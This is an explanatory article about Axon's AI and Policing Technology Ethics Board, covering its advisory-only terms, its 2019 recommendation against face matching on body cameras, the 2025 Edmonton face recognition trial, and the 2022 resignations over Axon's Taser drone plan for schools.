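# Axon's AI Ethics Board: the 2019 face recognition report, the Taser drone plan and the 2022 resignations

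## Axon and the terms on which it set up its ethics board

Axon Enterprise is an American company that makes Taser stun guns, police body cameras and software that police agencies use to store their video. In April 2018 it set up an outside panel, the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, to advise it on the ethics of products in development. The next year the board recommended against face matching (identifying a person by comparing a face with a database), and Axon said it would not sell face matching on its body cameras. In June 2022 Axon announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools, a use the board had never evaluated, and nine of the twelve members resigned. In both cases the founding terms were that Axon would consult the board but make every decision itself.

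### The company

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, has led the company since 1993. It was called Taser International until 2017. The new name was part of Smith's plan to put body cameras and data storage ahead of stun guns, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. When it changed its name, the company offered any American police agency free body cameras and a year's subscription to Evidence.com, its online platform for storing police footage. By February 2018, more than half of the police agencies in major American cities had bought Axon's cameras or software, by the company's count, Drew Harwell of *The Washington Post* (2018) reported. Agencies had by then uploaded more than 20 petabytes of video, photographs and case documents. Axon's revenue reached $2.8 billion in 2025, with 43% coming from software and services, according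 to its annual report (Axon, 2026).

Subscriptions gave Axon a commercial interest in face recognition. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) noted that cameras were getting cheaper and that a live recognition feature could help sell the software that went with them. Axon could also introduce the feature quickly. Harwell wrote that a police department that already had the cameras might receive it much like a software update, without having to choose a new supplier. Smith said in April 2018 that Axon was not building such a system but had it "under active consideration".

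### The members

The ethics board first met on 26 April 2018, at Axon's headquarters in Scottsdale, Arizona. Axon announced eight members that day and promised one or two public reports a year on their work (Axon, 2018). It added three more members in March 2019, bringing the total to eleven.

Four of the eleven board members came from policing: Vera Bumpers, chief of the Houston Metro Police; Walter McNeil, a Florida sheriff; Jim Bueermann, president of the Police Foundation; and Kathleen O'Toole, who had led the police in Boston and Seattle. Ali Farhadi was a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and Miles Brundage was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Barry Friedman, Christy Lopez and Tracy Ann Kosa held posts at law schools. Jeremy Gillula was a technologist who worked on privacy and civil liberties. Mecole Jordan ran the United Congress of Community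 and Religious Organizations. Police Magazine's *Axon Expands AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board with New Members* (2019) covered the later appointments of Jordan, Lopez and O'Toole.

Axon picked the first board members, consulting some of them about the others. For the 2019 additions, the original members suggested names and the sitting board ratified them. This account comes from the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the fullest public description of how the arrangement worked. Insiders wrote the report while they were on good terms with the company.

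### What Axon promised

At the first meeting the members drew up six operating principles, written as commitments from Axon to the board. The first and most important was that Axon would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any AI application or police technology it was considering that might carry substantial ethical risks, and how to proceed most ethically. Before launching new products that raised ethical concerns, Axon would also discuss them with the board so that members could offer guidance.

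The wording covered any new "police technology", so a weapon with no AI in it could fall within the promise. But it left Axon a good deal of room. Nobody outside the company had the job of deciding which risks were substantial. The discussion only had to take place before a product launched, which can be long after the design is fixed. After the discussion, Axon did not have to wait for a recommendation, follow one, or explain why it had rejected one.

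The remaining five principles dealt with information. Axon undertook to tell the board

- which tools it was building so that others could oversee the use of its products in the field;
- the reasoning behind its algorithms, how people might misuse them, and what it was doing to prevent that;
- what data it had trained each model on, and what it had done about bias in those data;
- every input that an algorithm used when running;
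- its measures for data security and privacy.

These are demanding commitments for a company to make to outsiders, and the ethics board called Axon "fastidious" in keeping them during the first year. But each one only requires Axon to disclose information. In the same report, the board said its purpose was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Gillula was blunter a few months earlier, telling MuckRock that, as far as he knew, the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything: "more our power is the ability to speak". The limits of the role were therefore public, and the members knew them when they took it on. Most said they were drawn by the promise of independence and access to information, and by the chance to influence a company that sold to so many police forces.

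Members tried to get an earlier deadline than the first principle set. They wanted to see a product before Axon began to design it, when they might still talk the company out of the idea or change the design before changes became too expensive. Axon filled much of the first two meetings with presentations to comply with the principles, which left members little time to deliberate. They learned about one product in development only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. They attributed this to the rush of briefing a new board and saw no ill intent. Axon then began to send briefings and short videos before meetings, and to schedule the meetings around its product timelines.

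### Money, staff and confidentiality

The full board met twice a year, usually over two days. Smith attended regularly, as did Axon's heads of AI and information security. Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, or $15,000 in a normal year, and Axon paid for travel. Some members declined the honorarium or gave it to charity. If all eleven had accepted it, Axon would have paid $165,000 a year in fees.

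The board's staff came from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that Friedman directs. Some members had worried that meetings were not making enough progress, so Axon asked the centre to take over preparing for them. The other members did not object when told. The centre's staff set agendas, did research and drafted the board's reports, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon paid the centre $20,000 towards the cost of this work and of the first report. The sum was small, and the board published it along with the members' fees, but Axon had also chosen the first members, was paying them and their staff, and supplied nearly all the information they had about its unreleased products.

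Axon employees with ethical concerns could go to Mike Wagers, the company's liaison with the board, or to an ombudsperson whom the board chose each year from among its members. Wagers was an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command. The ombudsperson at the time of the report was Kosa, who had already met with employees. The board offered to hear concerns without attributing them to anyone.

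Every member signed a limited non-disclosure agreement. What a member could say depended on the state of the product:

| State of the product | What members could say in public |
|---|---|
| In development | Nothing: all information and discussion stayed confidential |
| Public | Members were free to discuss it |
| Abandoned before production | Nothing: the information stayed confidential |

Members could never disclose trade secrets, but they could discuss policing technology in general at any time. The ethics board knew of no case in which Axon had refused to release information that members wanted to share in response to a journalist's question.

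The board's power was its ability to speak, but under these terms members could not appeal to anyone outside the company while a product was still in development, which was when their advice was most useful. The term in the last row of the table also meant that if the board persuaded Axon to drop an idea, the public would normally never hear of it. The members wrote that their deliberations appeared to have changed both what Axon developed and how. That may well be true, but outsiders had few ways to check.

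### The civil rights groups' letter

On the day of the first meeting, 42 civil rights and community organisations sent the board an open letter. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, organised it with the technology policy group Upturn and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. The coalition announced the letter in *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon's Police Technology* (2018). The signatories included the ACLU, the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF (2018) hosts the full text, which contains four demands.

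The signatories wanted the board to start by declaring some products "categorically unethical to deploy", above all face recognition running on live video from body cameras. The groups wrote that "no policy or safeguard" could reduce the risks of this use enough for Axon ever to market it. The text is narrower than the outright ban on face recognition that Harwell described, because it singles out real-time analysis of body camera footage.

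The groups argued that the technology would never be perfectly accurate, that its error rates were likely to differ by race and gender, and that a false match in front of an armed officer could be fatal. They cited an MIT study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, a far simpler task than face matching. Harwell reported that the systems averaged 99% accuracy for lighter-skinned men and 70% for darker-skinned women. Better algorithms could narrow such gaps, but the groups' case against ever using the technology rests on other arguments, which do not depend on the error rate in the same way. People may stay away from a protest if any officer's camera can name them, even correctly. An alert might also lead an officer to see someone as more dangerous than they are and use more force.

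Smith told NPR that he shared the groups' concerns "philosophically" but thought it counterproductive to call a technology unethical and say that nobody should develop it. He argued that officers already make life-or-death decisions based on their own perceptions and prejudices, and that better information might improve those decisions. Some police forces also abuse batons and guns, he argued, but police still need them. It is fair to ask for a comparison with current practice, but Smith's argument does not quite answer the groups' objection. They had claimed that no safeguard would be good enough for this particular use, not that any risk of misuse rules a tool out. Smith replied with a general case for looking at benefits and risks in more detail.

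Second, the groups demanded that the board include, among others, survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence. They wrote that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred the people living in the most heavily policed communities. Harlan Yu, Upturn's director, made the same complaint about the board's membership in Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade*.

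The groups also wanted Axon to take responsibility for what customers did with its products. It could write bans on unethical uses into its contracts, withdraw products from agencies that broke them, or refuse to sell a feature to an agency without a proper policy. Where Axon could not limit the harm, they wanted the board to recommend against development or sale. This conflicted with the company's position in the early board meetings that it could not dictate policy to its customers or monitor them for misuse. The ethics board largely sided with the groups and kept pushing back, arguing that Axon already controlled some aspects of how agencies used its products.

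The last demand was for the board to review all of Axon's digital products, including Evidence.com and Axon Citizen, a service through which the public sends tips and evidence to the police. The board admitted that it fell short of this. Its members had neither the time nor the expertise to vet everything, so they concentrated on AI products under consideration or in development. They received only a short briefing on the Taser 7 and the latest body camera.

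Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most of them declined, partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. Gillula joined the board in a personal capacity, although EFF, where he was technology policy director, signed the letter. EFF said that he had recused himself from the letter and that nobody should attribute his work on the board to the organisation.

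In 2019 the ethics board replied that it disagreed, "with respect", about confidentiality. It wrote that the agreements had let Axon's engineers answer detailed questions candidly and had not stopped members from speaking publicly about the company. It conceded more on membership. It did not claim to represent everyone with a stake in Axon's products, agreed that it was less diverse than it should be, and regretted the absence of the people who had declined to join. By then it counted "at least one member from affected communities", which fell far short of putting those communities at the centre. Some members also disliked the idea of a self-perpetuating board, and in April 2019 they discussed a more orderly way of nominating new members but did not yet settle on a procedure.

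## Face recognition: the 2019 report, Axon's pledge and the Edmonton trial

The ethics board spent more time on face recognition in its first year than on any other subject, and face recognition was the first technology it took a public position on. Between the board's second and third meetings, members formed a subcommittee that included Axon employees to discuss it by phone. The board studied outside research, sent Axon detailed questions about what its cameras could do, and published its conclusions in June 2019. All eleven members agreed to them, including the four from policing.

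### Three technologies under one name

The Axon AI Ethics Board used Axon's own distinctions between three tasks. *Face detection* finds a face in an image. *Face re-identification* picks out a face that the software has already marked in the same video. Only *face matching* establishes who the person is.

In 2019 Axon was working on detection and re-identification, mainly for Redaction Assistant, a tool that helps police redact body camera footage so they can release it. The members strongly supported this, because the expense of redaction can keep footage from the public. Axon told them that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, although the company followed the research closely and did some of its own. The members pointed out in a footnote that Axon would keep whatever it learned from this work and could adapt it to other uses.

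### The evaluation framework and three use cases

The board weighed benefits against drawbacks in four steps. Members described a particular use without settling the details of the product, assessed its benefits, assessed its drawbacks, and then considered how design could improve the balance. They could repeat the steps, and they sometimes stopped at the second because they found no meaningful benefit.

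The board's framework consisted mainly of questions about benefits and costs. On benefits, the members asked how big the problem was, how likely the technology was to solve it, and what people might do to evade it. "Law enforcement needs" did not count as an end in itself, so someone had to name the public safety goal. On costs, they asked whether police could misuse the tool, whether it would lead to more stops and arrests, who would hold the data, and how other companies would respond to Axon's precedent. They did not expect the framework to calculate an answer, and they could not put numbers on every step.

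The members then applied it to three uses of face matching that they had worked out with Axon staff. Axon was not necessarily planning any of them, and all three were among the less controversial uses.

In the first, an officer stops a driver who has forgotten her licence and uses face matching to confirm who she is. The apparent benefit is that the officer would not have to take her to the station, but the members did not know how often that happens. Their police colleagues had heard informally that it might be fairly common, which the board did not think was enough evidence. Asking for the driver's consent would not solve the problem, because people often do not feel free to refuse a police officer. The board cited research on North Carolina traffic stops, which found that black men were twice as likely as white men to undergo a consent search.

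Another use was finding missing people, such as abducted children or older people with dementia, whose relatives had added them to the system. The members thought this the most compelling use, but asked whether the police or a third party should hold the register.

The last was a short "most wanted" list drawn up by local police. The members saw many benefits in finding the most serious violent offenders. They worried about a list of everyone with an open warrant, because most open warrants in the United States are for low-level offences. New Jersey's Supreme Court had just dismissed nearly 790,000 such warrants. In Ferguson, Missouri, African Americans were the defendants behind 92% of the municipal court's arrest warrants in 2013, and cameras that searched for everyone with an open warrant would repeat that disparity in the people they flagged.

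The members neither approved nor rejected any of the three cases. They had picked relatively easy ones and found each harder than it looked.

### The six conclusions

The board mainly concluded in its 2019 report that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It gave little weight to claims of 99% accuracy that left out the test conditions, because distance, lighting, viewpoint and camera movement all affect the result. It opposed deployment until the technology performed far better, and equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups. At the time, the technology produced more false positives and false negatives for people of colour than for white people, for women than for men, and for young people than for older ones. The board called these disparities "a complete non-starter" because they would make policing even more unequal. It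 left open whether body cameras with face recognition could be ethical once the technology had improved, although the civil rights groups that wrote to it in 2018 had wanted it to say they never could be.

The board also preferred discussing two error rates to discussing "accuracy": false positives, where the software declares a match for the wrong person, and false negatives, where it misses a listed person. Stricter software generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In a search for a missing person, extra false positives may be worth accepting. With a wanted list, a false positive can make an officer expect trouble when approaching an innocent person.

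An invented example shows how a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose 50 officers each scan 500 faces a day, and 1 face in 5,000 belongs to a listed person. Their cameras would scan 5 listed people and 24,995 others each day. Software that catches 90% of listed people and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else would produce 4 or 5 true alerts and about 25 false ones. It would classify 99.9% of faces correctly, but roughly 85% of its alerts would be false.

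If the software were stricter, falsely matching only 0.01% of unlisted faces but catching only 70% of listed people, the day's total would fall to 2 or 3 false alerts and 3 or 4 true ones, and the software would miss one or two listed people. Unequal error rates also matter. If the original 0.1% false match rate is an average of 0.15% for one half of the population and 0.05% for the other, about 19 of the 25 false alerts fall on the first half.

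Board members repeatedly discussed mission creep, the risk that a police force would buy face recognition for one purpose and use it for another. They therefore refused to endorse any version that customers could completely customise. They wanted Axon to sell a specific product, with its uses restricted at the time of sale and technical barriers to running a less accurate algorithm on the camera. They leaned towards cameras that check a face once and keep no image.

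The board's members also held that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open and democratic process. This did not have to mean a public vote, but institutions other than the police had to take part. For example, police officials often chose which photo database to use with little public input, although reasonable people disagree about the choice. Mugshots keep the database small but reflect a history of unequal arrests, while driving licence photographs spread the burden more evenly over far more people. The members did not think companies could regulate themselves or that courts could keep up, so they called for legislation.

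The last two conclusions were that developers should show that a product has real benefits before anyone discusses its drawbacks, and that any assessment should reflect how police actually behave and what the hardware can do. Camera batteries, for example, could not support face scanning through a whole shift, so an officer would probably have to start each scan. The members thought this allowed for a useful control, because the officer could be required to state a reason or ask a supervisor first.

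### What Axon pledged

The board asked Axon to commit "not to proceed with the development of face matching products". Smith responded the same day that, consistent with the recommendation, Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019). The board's request covered developing the products, while Smith's quoted response covered commercializing them on body cameras.

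| | The board's recommendation | Smith's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Developing face matching products | Commercialising them |
| Products | All, including body cameras and Evidence.com | Body cameras |
| Duration | No deployment at least until the technology was far more accurate and equally reliable across groups | "At this time" |

The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* announced that Axon had agreed to the recommendation against development. Smith did not go that far, and he added that face matching deserved further research. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* quoted Axon's plan to look for ways to "de-bias algorithms as the board recommends". The board had asked Axon to stop developing face matching products and to invest in making the algorithms work equally well for everyone,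 but it did not say where research ends and development begins.

It is hard to tell how much the board changed Axon's position. Smith had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. In May 2019 he told Quartz that Axon had paused, and pointed out that competitors such as Motorola already sold face recognition to police. Politicians were also moving to restrict the technology. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face surveillance that month, Oakland and Somerville were close to doing the same, and a California bill would have kept face recognition off police body cameras, as EFF noted.

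Axon probably gave up little by making the pledge in 2019, since it was not about to sell the product. The board may still have contributed to the pause, as it had been discussing face recognition with Smith since 2018. It also got the company to take a public position, alongside published reasons that others could later use to judge it.

### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, the capital of Alberta, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face matching. By then, the ethics board had been gone for three years. Up to 50 officers began using the cameras the next day, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), and no police force had tested Axon's version before.

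The software ran whenever an officer's camera was actively recording, but in a "Silent Mode" that gave the officer no alerts. Specially trained officers reviewed the footage later and checked possible matches. The police promised to delete the still images after the test and to keep the original video under their normal rules. They planned to run the trial through December, in daylight only.

Reports differ on the size of the watch list. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* gave 6,341 people, while others gave about 7,000. The Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado explains the difference with two separate police lists, one of 6,341 people under a "flag or caution", for instance as violent, armed or an escape risk, and one of 724 people with serious warrants. The total is 7,065 if nobody was on both.

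Axon does not make its own face matching model, and it declined to name the supplier. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported in April that documents obtained by CBC News identified the supplier as the Israeli company Corsight AI. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. Corsight also holds a quality mark from the British Standards Institution, awarded after an independent assessment. In Edmonton, a "critical fault" stopped all matching for a week. The police asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, but it is unclear whether the request was granted.

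Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the police had gone ahead without her approval. Her office received their privacy impact assessment only on the afternoon of the announcement, according to an *Edmonton Journal* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for feedback on it. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," McLeod said, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The two positions did not entirely conflict, since privacy law can apply to a pilot without obliging the police to wait. But even if the police read the rule correctly, receiving the assessment the day before the month-long trial gave McLeod almost no chance to change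 it.

In a post on the company's website, Smith defended the trial as field research and wrote, "This is not a launch" (Axon (2025)). He argued that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that it had since become much more accurate and oversight frameworks clearer. He also wrote that face recognition was already in phones, airports and stadiums, so the important question was how police would use it. Pixel Envy objected that people choose to unlock a phone with their face, while passers-by have no such choice about an officer's camera.

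Smith's case for field testing is stronger. The board had insisted on judging the technology under real conditions, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce. Friedman, a former chair of the board, also called a pilot "a great idea" in principle. But he told the Associated Press that this one lacked transparency and accountability. "They found an agency willing to go ahead", he said. He wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations and wanted local legislators to deliberate before police adopted the technology.

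### The trial against the 2019 conditions

Smith's pledge did not clearly rule out the trial, since "at this time" sets no date and a test is not necessarily a sale. The board's recommendation clearly ruled it out unless the 2019 conditions had since been met. The members had intended to return to the question of body cameras once those conditions were met, but by 2025 the board no longer existed.

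Smith's claim that face recognition technology had improved is plausible after six years. But Friedman was still asking for the evidence when the trial began, so outsiders could not tell whether the technology had become reliable enough. A trial in daylight also could not show how the cameras perform at night.

Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", so by its own account it had not shown that it met the condition of equal performance. Unequal errors are a practical worry in Edmonton, where relations between the police and Indigenous and Black residents are sometimes "frosty", according to Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta.

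The Edmonton trial did well on false positives and false negatives. Without live alerts, a false match could not put an officer on guard against an innocent person. Reviewers could also count the false matches afterwards. Counting the misses is harder, because someone has to find the listed people whom the software failed to match.

**Limits on use.** The police searched for people on defined lists, which is better than letting each officer use the system on anyone. But only the 724 people with serious warrants resemble the board's "most wanted" case. The other list was almost nine times as long and included people because of earlier dealings with the police, even if no one was looking for them. Taproot Edmonton reported that the documents CBC obtained also contained language that could allow the sharing of sensitive data.

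The police hoped that alerts would eventually make officers safer, and planned to assess the safety benefits after the test. The board wanted evidence of the problem first, such as how often officers are harmed because they do not recognise someone dangerous. The police announcement gave no such figure. The silent trial could not show that alerts protect officers, because no officer received one.

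The board had imagined that an officer would deliberately start a scan and perhaps give a reason for it. In Edmonton, an officer who pressed record for any ordinary purpose also started face matching on everyone in view. Alberta had required its police to wear body cameras in 2023, partly for transparency. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, argued that the trial turned cameras meant for monitoring the police into a tool for surveillance of the public.

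**Democratic authorisation.** The Edmonton Police Commission, a body separate from the police, reviewed the project in September 2025, before the trial began, and had no objections because it was only a proof of concept. But the public heard of the trial one day before it started, far short of the open process with room for objection that the board had called for. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, and the commission's chair, Ben Henderson, disagreed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada.

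In April 2026 McLeod was still reviewing the privacy assessment, months after the planned end of the trial. Henderson expected the police to report on the results before taking any further action. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta did not mention the trial in the posts on its *What's New* page from 21 October to 2 December 2026.

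## Taser drones: the board's vote, the school announcement and the resignations

In 2021 Axon told the ethics board that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. Dastin and Dave reported in *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) that the company had been exploring the idea since at least 2016. The board spent more than a year on the proposal. A subcommittee did research, consulted Axon staff and drafted recommendations. Axon eventually agreed that the board could publish a full report on its decision.

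*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), published after the board had collapsed, gives the fullest account of the board's deliberations. Its authors include nine former members who had resigned in protest, so it is not a neutral source, but it presents the case for the drone as well as the case against it.

### The one use the board evaluated

A Taser fires barbed probes that deliver an electric current and make the target's muscles contract. The Taser 7 has a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually need to be closer than that to hit reliably. Someone with a knife could cover 25 feet in about 1.8 seconds, based on a police rule of thumb that the average person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds. Officers facing an armed person may therefore use a gun, which works from further away. With a Taser mounted on a drone, an officer could stay back while the drone flew within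 range.

The board evaluated Taser drones only for police use against armed people whom officers could not approach safely. Several members considered other uses, such as crowd control at protests and border patrol, unacceptable from the start. As with face matching, the board tested the idea on a relatively favourable case. Friedman said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that police members described people whom officers had shot and whom a weapon like this might have saved.

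### The safeguards

The members first designed a pilot with every safeguard they thought necessary. They then voted on whether it should go ahead, assuming that Axon would adopt all of them. The main ones were:

- A person would make every decision to fire. Operators could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the agency's policy.
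- An agency would need authorisation from legislators, as well as an internal policy banning every use it did not expressly permit. One member thought the internal policy was enough.
- Axon would vet its customers and be able to disable or take back units from any agency that misused them.

Operators would also have to be at the scene and, unless it was unsafe, keep both the drone and the suspect in sight. Axon would never mount a gun on the device.

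The board did not set a figure for how accurate the weapon had to be or settle when an officer could fire it. American courts judge police use of force partly from the viewpoint of an officer on the spot, who may reasonably fear for their own safety. A drone operator well out of reach has less to fear, so the rules for ordinary Tasers might be too permissive for a drone.

### What research showed about Tasers

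Board members wanted to know whether police use more force overall once they have Tasers. Axon agreed to fund a literature review, which Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash wrote. They found that most existing studies could not establish cause and effect. Three studies could, at least in part, and their results were mixed.

In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers. Officers used them where they had previously used milder force or none, and they did not fire their guns any less. Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012, which suggests that training also affected how much force officers used.

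A Las Vegas experiment was more encouraging. Officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and higher levels of force, but this was a training exercise and they were in no danger, so they might have acted differently on the street.

In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser. Tasers were not randomly assigned, so more aggressive officers may have signed up for them first. Most British officers also carry no gun, so there is less lethal force for a Taser to replace.

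None of the three studies involved drones, and either side could use the Chicago result. A flying Taser would probably not help if Chicago officers kept firing their guns because having a Taser does not change how they react to an armed person, but it might help if they fired because the person was out of Taser range. The version of the review that Friedman and colleagues cite dates from December 2022, seven months after the vote, so members may not have had its findings when they decided.

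### The 8-4 vote

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. Friedman chaired the meeting and called it "easily our most fraught ever". All twelve members agreed that the United States urgently needed to reduce police shootings and that the drone might help.

The four members who supported the pilot noted that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people over the past year, and thought a remote Taser could give officers another option in many of those encounters. They took the dangers seriously but thought the safeguards reduced them enough to justify a trial in a few cities. For some, it was especially important that legislators would have to approve any deployment. Members also thought Axon might set a high standard for competitors if it reached the market first.

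The eight opponents accepted that the drone could save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but they doubted that police agencies would follow those safeguards. Many agencies already had policies on Tasers, yet officers had used the weapons on young children and on people in handcuffs. Officers who break such rules often face few consequences, because a doctrine called qualified immunity blocks many civil suits against them and their employers almost always pay any damages.

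The quality of policing also varies enormously across the country's roughly 18,000 agencies, and the board had designed its pilot for an ideal one. Axon would not learn much from vetting an agency about the officers the agency might hire later. One study found that in an average year, just under 1,100 police officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a police agency.

Members raised other possible harms. Operators who see people only as figures on a screen may find it easier to use force. Competitors might copy the drone without the safeguards, or with deadlier weapons. Some members also thought that expensive weapons could take money from alternatives to a police response, such as those for mental health crises. The benefits would be much smaller in countries where police rarely shoot anyone. In the most recent year of data, police killed eleven people in Germany and three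 in England and Wales.

The majority's argument is stronger against general sale than against a pilot. Axon could have chosen a few well-run agencies, and bad results could have ended the project. But a successful trial would have shown little about how other agencies would behave, and by then Axon would have had a working product and a success to advertise. The case for a pilot therefore depended largely on whether anyone could stop the product from spreading afterwards.

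The members had insisted on the controls a pilot program would need in case Axon went ahead anyway. They had just begun writing their public report when the company switched to a different plan.

### From Uvalde to the announcement

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Earlier that month another gunman had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York.

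On Tuesday 31 May an Axon employee told Friedman by email that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency video meeting that night. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), and Friedman repeatedly urged Axon not to go public.

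On Thursday 2 June Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of the drone. It promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which carries Associated Press stories, reports that Axon had so far produced computer-generated pictures and run an internal test of firing Taser darts from a flying drone. Axon disclosed the board's vote about 1,200 words into the press release, and said it had asked the board to look at the subject again in light of the shootings.

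The board responded with a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable". Axon posted the statement on Twitter hours after the announcement, when the company was already facing a wave of criticism. But Axon's shares rose by nearly 6%.

### How the school plan differed from the pilot

In Smith's concept video, the drones sat in school ceilings inside units that looked like smoke detectors. If a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained remote pilot would take control of a drone and find the gunman using the building's cameras. Smith suggested the drone might carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker, and that the pilot could ram the gunman with it if the darts failed, as Barrett reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022).

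| | The police pilot | The school plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace a gun when approaching an armed person is dangerous | Stop a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds |
| Location | Wherever officers met an armed person | Schools and other public buildings, with drones installed in advance |
| Operator | An officer at the scene, with the suspect in sight where safe | A remote pilot |
| Cameras | Video of each incident | A network of building cameras with live feeds |

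Under the school plan, a human operator would still decide whether to fire, which was one of the board's main safeguards. But the press release did not mention a supervisor lock-out, and a remote pilot could not meet the requirement to be at the scene. Board members had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it or designed safeguards for it.

### The members' objections

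Many board members thought the plan would not work. "Drones can't fly through closed doors," Friedman told the Associated Press, and gunmen often shut themselves in classrooms, as the one in Uvalde did. Many gunmen also wear body armour, which can stop Taser probes. Smith replied that drones could enter rooms through special vents, and Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. Smith also acknowledged that a drone without a Taser might be enough to distract a gunman, which would weaken the case for arming it.

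Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had joined the board as Mecole Jordan, objected to the scale of the plan. Nobody can predict which school a gunman will attack, so Axon would have to equip all of them. Smith estimated that a system would cost each school about $1,000 a year, but the product did not yet exist.

The cameras also troubled members. The board had warned Axon for years against persistent real-time surveillance, and several members expected schools to use the system for everyday discipline. Friedman and colleagues cite research that links school surveillance to more suspensions, and Black students are four times more likely than others to attend a heavily monitored school. Danielle Citron, a law professor on the board, worried that a child could hack an armed drone in a classroom.

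Members also objected to how Axon had made its decision. They thought two days' notice of a finished announcement fell short of the consultation the company had promised in 2018. Although Jordan-McBride had voted for the police pilot, she considered the school plan "an emotional response that wasn't completely thought through".

### Why Smith went public

Smith said he was "catastrophically disappointed" with the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He thought the country was arguing fruitlessly about guns and that proposals to arm teachers were misguided. He believed the public would consider his idea seriously only while the shooting was fresh. He told the Associated Press that in six months people would forget the pain and focus on what could go wrong. He denied that he was trying to profit from the tragedy and said he wanted to hear from far more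 people than the board.

Smith's argument about public attention explains why he wanted to speak in early June, but not why he had to announce a development programme with delivery dates to start a conversation. Friedman pointed out that Axon's own timetable put the product a couple of years away, so a few weeks of consultation would have made little difference. Smith may have been right that a later announcement would have met more scepticism, but that was also a reason for the board to prefer waiting.

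### The resignations and the pause

On Friday 3 June Smith defended the plan in a question session on Reddit. EFF had encouraged critics to ask difficult questions there. Smith conceded that "drones in schools can sound nuts" and told the Associated Press that he hoped the board members would stay.

On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then announced that "in light of feedback" Axon was pausing the project. The next day the members published a formal statement, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) said the board had thirteen members, but the former members and Reuters both put the number at twelve.

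Axon announced the pause the day before the members announced their resignations, but Smith already knew that they were leaving. In his statement on the pause, he called it "unfortunate" that some members had "chosen to withdraw". Friedman and colleagues say that Axon paused the project in light of the resignations.

The resignations were probably the immediate cause of the pause. Public criticism had been heavy since Thursday, but Smith kept defending the plan through Friday. By Sunday he had also lost three quarters of his ethics board, and the story was about to appear in the press. The public criticism also mattered, because it made the resignations more damaging and Axon had already responded to it once by posting the board's dissent. The sources do not show how much each contributed. The pause also required little of Axon, which had no product to withdraw and promised only to consult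 further.

### The Taser drone since 2022

The former members published their report on 24 January 2023. They concluded that police should not have armed drones until the country had better systems for holding officers accountable. They also called the school plan unrealistic and a distraction from the availability of powerful guns.

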